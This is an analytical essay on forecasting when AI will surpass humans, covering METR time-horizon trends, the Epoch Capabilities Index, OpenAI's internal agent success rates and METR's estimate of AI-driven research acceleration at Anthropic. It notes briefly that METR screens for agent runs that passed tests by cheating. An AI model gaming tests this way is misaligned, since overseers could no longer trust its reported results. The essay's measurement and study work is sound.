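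Averaging many forecasts reduces errors that differ from person to person. If 100 people are each wrong by about 20 years in random directions, their average will typically be wrong by only about two. But if all of them are also ten years too late for the same reason, the average will still be about ten years too late, even with 10,000 people. Forecasters can come to share an error by following one another's estimates. The wording of a question can also shift everyone's answers in the same direction, which is why two large groups of AI researchers could differ by 17 years on the date of the same event. These averages are rough evidence that informed people take both the 2030s and the second half of the century seriously, but they can't show whether 2047 or 2050 is the better estimate.

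### A date without a test

Even a perfect average of forecasts would be useless if nobody could tell whether the predicted event had happened. At the end of 2027, two people could agree on every fact about the best model and still disagree about whether the slogan "AGI 2027" had come true, much as Dean Ball and Ajeya Cotra disagreed over Claude Opus 4.5.

The heads of AI companies often forecast AGI without defining it clearly. 80,000 Hours summarises their position in January 2025 as AGI within two to five years, with about a 25% chance by 2026, and lists their definition as unclear. It is now the end of 2026, and there is still no way to tell whether that forecast was right. The Metaculus question has odd conditions, but someone can at least test a machine for two hours and see whether it passes.

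## What do trends in measured AI ability predict?

Researchers can estimate when AI will surpass humans by measuring what AI systems can do each year and extending the trend. This avoids some problems with surveys that ask people for a date, but researchers still have to choose what to measure, how far to extend the trend and what level would count as surpassing humans.

The best-known trend comes from METR, which ran the trials with open-source developers. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed rating an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

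### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates.

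Next, METR gives an AI agent the same tasks and the tools it needs, and lets it try each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed the test by cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and *b* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 4 hours, a 90% horizon of under 2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR reports the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% one, because measuring it would require a large number of very short tasks.

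Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

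### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time could manage tasks of about an hour. After METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days (METR, 2026), but recent models were improving faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new results, estimated that the horizon was growing about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024.

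*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

METR needed harder tasks because the models could already do nearly all of the existing ones. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR. If a model passes almost every task, the results show that its time horizon is long but not how long. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the 95% interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was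 unreliable on that set of tasks.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. By the time researchers finish, they may need even longer tasks to test the next models.

### Extending the line

We can extrapolate by dividing the target length by the present horizon and counting how many doublings that takes. The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. A full-time worker does about 167 hours a month, which is 6.2 times that horizon, or 2.6 doublings.

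| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months (autumn 2029) | 67 months (mid-2032) |

An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the predicted dates. If the true horizon today is half of 27 hours, every date is later by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate or 7 months at the slower one. Even the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans only 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate.

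Requiring more reliability also delays the dates by a fixed amount, so long as the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, as METR says they roughly have. The preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. That difference is 2.4 doublings, which take eight to nine months at the faster rate and 17 months at the slower one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has the data for 95% or 99%. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but requiring those higher levels would delay the forecast dates by only a few more doublings, unless the horizons at those levels grow more slowly.

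The assumption that the line stays straight is harder to defend. Suppose a horizon has been one hour, two hours and four hours in three successive years. Steady doubling predicts 8 hours next year and 1,024 hours ten years after the first measurement. But the formula 1 + *n*/2 + *n*²/2, where *n* is the number of years since the first measurement, fits the same three points and predicts 7 hours next year and 56 hours at ten years. Next year's result would barely distinguish the two, although their ten-year predictions differ by a factor of about 18.

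METR has many more than three data points, and found that an exponential curve fits them much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. It saw no sign of the growth levelling off, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so this isn't strong evidence against growth levelling off later.

Growth could slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent speed came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could very quickly increase the computing power they used for it while it was a small share of their total, but they can't keep increasing it that fast once it is a large share. However, Redwood Research estimated this year that progress would be faster in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful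 for AI research itself. The November doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that growth had not slowed by then.

METR's practical use of the trend is much more cautious than the table. When it assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used the trend to put an upper limit on what OpenAI might build in the following six months, a period of less than two doublings even at the faster rate.

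### No horizon clearly equals human ability

Extrapolating the trend predicts when AI will reach a particular time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon would mean that AI had surpassed people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* raised this problem in 2025, when readers took the seven-month doubling trend to mean that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

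The scale has no upper limit, because it measures tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them, and there is no length at which skilled people stop succeeding. A system that could do everything people can do would therefore have an infinite horizon. For AI to reach that point, its horizon would at some stage have to grow faster than any steady doubling, so the dates in the table could be too late. Some forecasting models include this kind of acceleration.

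But an AI system may not need a very long time horizon to do very long projects. A company builds a new product over several years by dividing the work into jobs that last days or weeks, and most of its staff never understand the whole project. AI agents could divide up work in the same way. METR tries to exclude tasks that anyone could easily split. It would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, whereas debugging a complicated system is one long task because each fix reveals something that affects the next. Most big projects are a mixture of the two. AI Productivity reports Ajeya Cotra's view that the concept of a time horizon "starts to break down" above 100 hours.

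METR measures a task's length by how long it takes contractors who are new to it, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the project for years might need much less time. METR gives this as one reason why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do everything an experienced employee does in a day.

The same model can also have very different horizons on different kinds of work. When *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, GPT-5's horizon was 14.5 hours, over six times METR's figure. The doubling time was 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, so the two benchmarks differed much more in level than in growth rate. METR found something similar in other fields, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A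 thousandfold difference would take three years to make up at the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who doesn't want to depend on one set of tasks can use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI introduced in October 2025. The index addresses a common problem with benchmarks. Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is better, and scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones.

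Epoch AI uses at least four scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. Few models have taken the same tests, but overlaps connect them. If models A and B took one test and models B and C took another, Epoch can compare A with C through B. Its method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

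The slope *a* measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to match all the known scores as closely as possible, then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

METR uses the same curve. It bases a task's difficulty on the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, while Epoch estimates difficulty from how well models perform. It is therefore unsurprising that Epoch's index rises roughly in a straight line while METR's time horizons keep doubling, since a quantity grows exponentially when its logarithm rises in a straight line.

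Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models not trained to do this have improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

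The 80% time horizon has doubled for about every five points gained on the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points it would double every 3.7 months, which is very close to METR's latest figure. The agreement is reassuring, but the two measures aren't independent because both depend heavily on programming. The index also depends heavily on mathematics.

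Epoch AI tested four measures of AI progress in April 2026 and found acceleration in three. Those three concentrated on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easiest to use. Epoch found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, where models worked without outside tools, but it had too little early data to rule one out. The recent trend may be a good guide to when AI will surpass people at work that computers can check, but a poor guide for other work.

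Individual scores are also uncertain by several months of progress. Epoch estimated Gemini 3 Pro's score at 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to half a year of improvement at the recent rate. A new model's lead of two or three points over its rival may therefore mean very little.

### Does a point mean anything?

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability* (2026). Measuring how fast something improves requires an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, since the step from 10 to 11 degrees is as large as the step from 30 to 31. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. A better score on a good benchmark is evidence that one model is more capable than another, but it can't show how much more capable.

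On a test of making scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from 0% to 1% would change the world, while going from 80% to 81% would be a minor refinement. On a test of steering a car safely, the last percentage point might matter more than the first fifty. Likewise, the 14 points from 130 to 144 on the index may represent a larger or smaller improvement than the next 14.

METR's time horizon has the advantage of a real unit, hours of human working time, but going from one minute to two is not necessarily the same achievement as going from one month to two. The same models have improved steadily on Epoch's scale and exponentially on METR's, so whether AI appears to be improving exponentially depends partly on the choice of scale.

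Claims about how fast AI is improving depend on the scale used to measure ability. So do long extrapolations, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. The choice of scale matters less for forecasts of a particular event. If AI completes half of some fixed set of month-long tasks in September 2027, it does so whether the axis shows hours, logarithms or points. A forecaster can also take a scale on which past progress looked straight and check whether extending the line predicted the next few models well. The choice of scale becomes a problem when the forecast runs far beyond the data or ends at a point, such as "human level", that nobody has located on the scale.

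### From tidy tasks to messy ones

A different criticism is that benchmark tasks are easier than the work they are supposed to represent. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Witkin relies partly on differences that METR itself acknowledged. A program can score every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. The agent doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to ration a limited resource, and a mistake seldom has lasting consequences.

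Witkin also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too unlike typical programmers, which is a fair reason to distrust the exact number of hours. But if the contractors all took twice as long as the right comparison group would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be and the doubling time would be unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong only if the bias differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because fewer people complete the long ones.

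In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their results fell substantially when people judged the output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which can pass a patch that no maintainer would accept.

The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness can shrink. Still, a 27-hour horizon on checkable problems doesn't show that models can handle a 27-hour assignment to come up with a useful evaluation.

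### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

Critics have said that real work is harder than benchmarks, but until recently they couldn't say how much harder. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks given to them by OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

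A second *Research acceleration* (2026) post, published on 18 November, reported that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

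Two days later, the writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. Naam calculates that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of only about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The figure for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind released with its model Gemini Argon. Horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the charts imply.

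In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania cites this argument in reply to a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's trend and the Epoch index.

The 16-minute figure is compatible with agents completing nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours, although the two seem to conflict. A rough check is to treat OpenAI's two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through the two success rates.

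| OpenAI's internal tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2.2 hours | About 16 minutes |

Two points can't show whether the curve has the right shape, and 16 minutes is far shorter than any task used to draw it. Still, the result is close to Naam's and suggests why the 80% horizon looks so poor. Success on long tasks rose a lot, while estimated success on short ones hardly changed. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months.

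One plausible reason is that people give agents some requests that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of requests are like that, an agent must succeed on 94% of the feasible ones to reach 80% overall, so the 80% horizon is a much stricter measure than its name suggests. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and Naam says the conclusions still hold with it. But OpenAI has no comparison group of human engineers who had to finish the same requests without asking a question, so it is hard to know how demanding the 80% standard is.

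The hours aren't directly comparable either, because METR times outsiders, whereas estimates for internal tasks are presumably for someone who knows the company's systems. Naam notes that an expert may be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. If the full factor of ten applied, a 27-hour METR task would take an insider 2.7 hours, close to the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's figures imply at 50% success. At 80% success, the same correction would reduce Naam's gap at OpenAI from 33x to about 3x. Ten is the top of the range, so some of the gap is probably real. Redwood Research's estimate of a two- to threefold gap, though much smaller than Naam's, also suggests this.

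Changes in the tasks make the growth rate harder to interpret. METR gives every model the same problems, while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents each month. Success rates will understate the improvement if the researchers delegate harder work as models improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid delegating work that agents fail at. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, but nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

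Naam is therefore right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, but the 33x and 41x gaps reflect differences in people, tasks and standards as well as in ability. If the gap stayed constant, even 33x would be only about five doublings, which would delay a given horizon by about 18 or 35 months at METR's two growth rates.

A slower growth rate on real work would matter more. If OpenAI's 50% horizon kept doubling every five months from 2.2 hours, it would reach tasks that take an insider a month of work in about May 2029, and a year of work near the end of 2030. METR's faster trend reaches the same number of contractor hours in September 2027 and autumn 2028. The later dates are based on only seven months of data from one company, but the data comes from the kind of work that AI would have to take over to speed up its own development.

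## Is AI speeding up the development of AI?

Faster office work has little effect on when AI will surpass humans. If every accountant worked twice as fast, AI companies would still need about as long to build whatever their models lack, though richer customers might help pay for more computing power. Faster AI research can bring the date forward directly. A milestone that is ten years away at the present pace would be five years away if the pace doubled, and about seven if it rose by 40%.

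AI development could also keep speeding up, because a better model can help researchers build the next one sooner. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours calls this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement. AI companies haven't reached that point, but their researchers already rely heavily on AI.

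### Coding, research and progress

Claims that AI is speeding up AI development can refer to different things. Uplift on coding is how much faster a researcher produces code with AI. Uplift on research labour covers the whole job, including choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI research acceleration is how much faster a company's models improve because of AI.

If a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the task-share formula gives an uplift of 1.8x for the whole job. AI models won't necessarily improve 1.8 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. An experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week takes a week however quickly someone wrote its code.

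Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a rough formula for the combined effect. Thomas Kwa (2026) uses it in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a note for METR:

acceleration = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here *labour* is the uplift on research labour and *compute* is the factor by which computing power has grown. If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 1.8x makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, even though AI makes coding eight times as fast in this example. The exponents are rough estimates, and a larger exponent on labour would increase AI's effect.

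### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with internal data on computing power, staff numbers and code. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

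The main measurement in the public version uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

METR included three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, and they affect this result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7x acceleration without the newest models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate. Someone could still argue for that view from the released models alone.

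METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. This judgement is based partly on evidence METR could not publish and covers only well-specified tasks. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would be 1.2. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. The same calculation gives 1.2 times if the pace rose to 1.3, and 2.1 times if it rose to 3. These figures leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

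The 80% figure comes partly from ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it did so before October 2025 too, so steady growth in compute already contributed to the earlier pace. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

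Some direct evidence also comes from Anthropic. One of its researchers told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Rodriguez reports that early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising.

The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, which weakens this timing as evidence that AI was responsible. The case for AI as the main cause depends more on what happened during 2026, and Anthropic withheld most of the details.

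### How 12x among staff fits with 2x overall

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. In March 2026, the median in an Anthropic survey was 4x. Before that, Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude Opus 4.5 had reported a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to *wunan's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong.

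METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and they may be wrong about their own speed, as the developers in METR's first trial were. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report.

An average can also hide how much people differ. If eight people report 4x and two report 44x, the average is 12x, although the typical answer is 4x.

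Even accurate answers would not measure how much AI speeds up the company as a whole. Suppose each new model needs equal amounts of work from two teams, one after the other. AI makes the first team 23 times as fast and does nothing for the second. The average uplift across the two teams is 12x, but the model arrives only 1.9 times as fast, because the second team takes as long as before. Commenters on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, another LessWrong post, made the same general point. One replied that a company would move resources to whichever step was slowing it down. Anthropic can do this to some extent, but it can't instantly turn programmers into experts on another problem, or give every team more chips.

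Computing power limits the gain further. If the 12x figure were correct for all research labour while computing power stayed the same, Greenblatt's formula would give an acceleration of 3.9x. To reach 2x, the company would need an uplift of only about 3.5x on research labour.

Some of the extra work is also worth little, like the dashboard in METR's survey. Kwa gives examples from METR, where staff have used AI to chart the dependencies between a project's tasks and to redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check.

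Together, these effects are large enough to reconcile the two figures. If staff overestimate their speed by a factor of two, the true uplift is 6x. If that uplift applies to 86% of their work, their uplift on the whole job is 3.5x, which Greenblatt's formula converts to a 2x acceleration. Nobody knows whether these numbers are right, but the polls don't show that METR's estimate is far too low.

### What eight times as much code implies

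Code output offers a way to estimate researchers' uplift without asking them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a note, Kwa asks how much more research the extra code could represent.

The answer might depend on whether coding can substitute for other research work. A researcher who can write code with little effort might test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, so code would replace some of the thinking. But if every experiment needs the same amount of thought and discussion, more code is of little use without more of both.

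Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions. The higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not speed up anything else. If AI makes coding *g* times as fast, the uplift on all research labour, *U*, is:

*U* = (½ × *g*^(σ − 1) + ½)^(1/(σ − 1))

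When σ is zero, this is the task-share formula. When σ is 1, the formula is undefined, but its limit is the square root of *g*. The table applies the formula first to coding that is eight times as fast, and then to researchers producing eight times as much code.

| σ | Uplift if coding is 8x as fast | Uplift if code output is 8x | Coding speed needed for 8x output | Share of time then spent coding |
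| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.2x | 2.75x | 23x | 17% |
| 1 | 2.8x | 2.8x | 8x | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5x | 2.9x | 4.8x | 83% |

If we knew only that coding was eight times as fast, the uplift could be anywhere from 2.2x to 4.5x, depending on σ. But Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in output, which also depends on how researchers divide their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they will spend less time on it, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce that much. A smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because they will spend most of their time coding. This difference in speed-up almost cancels the direct effect of σ, so the uplift stays near 2.8x. Kwa points out that this is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when output rises by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4.

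Kwa also concludes from the calculation that coding can replace at least some other research work, as long as the new code is as useful as the old. If research needed the two in strictly fixed proportions, instant coding would give researchers twice as much time for everything else. That other work would still be a bottleneck, limiting them to at most twice as much code as before, so an eightfold increase would be impossible.

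That condition is doubtful. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's range to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines (interval 1.2 to 2.6) when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful output has risen by only 4.4x, and Kwa's uplift falls to about 2x.

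Wordy code probably doesn't explain most of the increase, though. Output at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so its code would have had to become much wordier to explain the later growth.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though other METR staff disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Greenblatt's formula converts that uplift into an acceleration of about 1.7x. This matches the contribution implied by METR's later estimates, but the match is weak support because both calculations rely on guesses and they cover different months. Any help AI gives with planning or interpreting experiments would raise Kwa's figure. For example, if AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest version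 of the calculation would give 3.2x instead of 2.8x.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on withheld material. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal.

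Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and could help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders with little way to test the 80% figure, which depends on those causes.

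Anthropic may have had reasons to bias the result in either direction. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome fast progress. But it had also promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, so it had a reason to report a number below two.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than 2x. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97x from the company's private data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early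 warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed its threshold of two years of AI progress in one.

### Was there just one jump?

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off improvement. Once Ord allows for this, the scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast as before.

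A rough calculation shows that a single jump could make a 1.4x speedup look like 1.8x. Anthropic estimated its trend before Mythos at about 13.6 points a year, and the Mythos preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. If the underlying pace had risen by 1.4x, a year's progress would be about 19 points. Adding the 5.8-point jump gives nearly 25 points, or 1.8 times the old rate.

Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the withheld evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, but people who haven't seen that evidence can't judge how well it supports the estimate.

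Later models are a better test of whether progress made a one-off jump. If it did, progress should return to a slower rate, and adding more models should lower the estimated acceleration. Adding Anthropic's newest models instead raised the estimate from 1.7x to 1.9x. This is some evidence against Ord's reading, unless the newer models also came from unusually large training runs. Even if Ord is right, with a 1.4x acceleration a milestone ten years away would still arrive in about seven.

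### More inputs, or catching up?

Research can also speed up because a company hires more researchers, buys better data or finds a more efficient way to train models, and Anthropic could have done any of these. METR lists such causes among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration.

Factors other than help from AI have mattered before. The industry-wide acceleration that Epoch AI found began around the time reasoning models arrived and developers let models use more computing power for each answer. People could have made these changes without much help from AI.

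On the other hand, a company needs growing inputs just to keep a steady pace, because the easiest improvements come first. METR says a marked acceleration would therefore be surprising, since Anthropic would have to expand its other inputs remarkably fast. Hiring would speed up progress only if staff numbers grew faster than the difficulty of the work. A large increase in research labour from AI could plausibly explain an acceleration, but outsiders would need figures for staff, data and experiments to estimate how much it contributed.

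A company that is behind can also improve quickly by adopting methods that its rivals have already shown to work. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4x, the same figure as Ord's but from a different calculation. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's early scores may have been unusually low for its actual ability, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd had considered catching up, chance and a one-off increase in computing power as explanations for the rapid progress earlier in the year.

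The economist Karthik Tadepalli searched public data for signs of catching up. Rodriguez says Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. That makes it less likely that Anthropic was only catching up, but public data can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

### Tasks that are easy to grade

Anthropic's index, like Epoch AI's, mostly measures tasks that a computer can check, so the measured pace could double while progress on messier work hardly changes. METR says it is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less precisely defined tasks.

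METR also sees evidence that an index can understate progress. Scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, yet models have begun to solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. An index can miss this kind of improvement if its tests no longer contain hard enough problems.

The objection applies only partly to AI research. Much of the work has a measurable result, such as cheaper training, but Anthropic has described its own model, Claude, as weak at choosing goals. If choosing goals is the step that limits progress, faster work on tasks with clear answers will help less and less.

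### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI's figures for the research tasks its agents complete show what the agents can do, but not how much they speed up the company's progress. The company says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance AI research, and hopes to have one by March 2028.

A closer comparison comes from OpenAI's own capability index, where scores have risen about a sixth faster since August 2025 than the recent trend on Epoch AI's index for the best models from any company. That is much less than Anthropic's 1.9x, though the two indexes may not measure quite the same thing, and OpenAI may already have been improving faster than that trend. At face value, the comparison suggests that Anthropic's doubling does not represent the whole industry.

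### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI models speed up the research that produces the next ones. This feedback loop does not automatically make progress ever faster, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose a company takes 12 months to make progress that used to take two years. If each such step doubles the speed of research and later steps are no harder, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks. The company would complete any number of steps within two years of starting the first.

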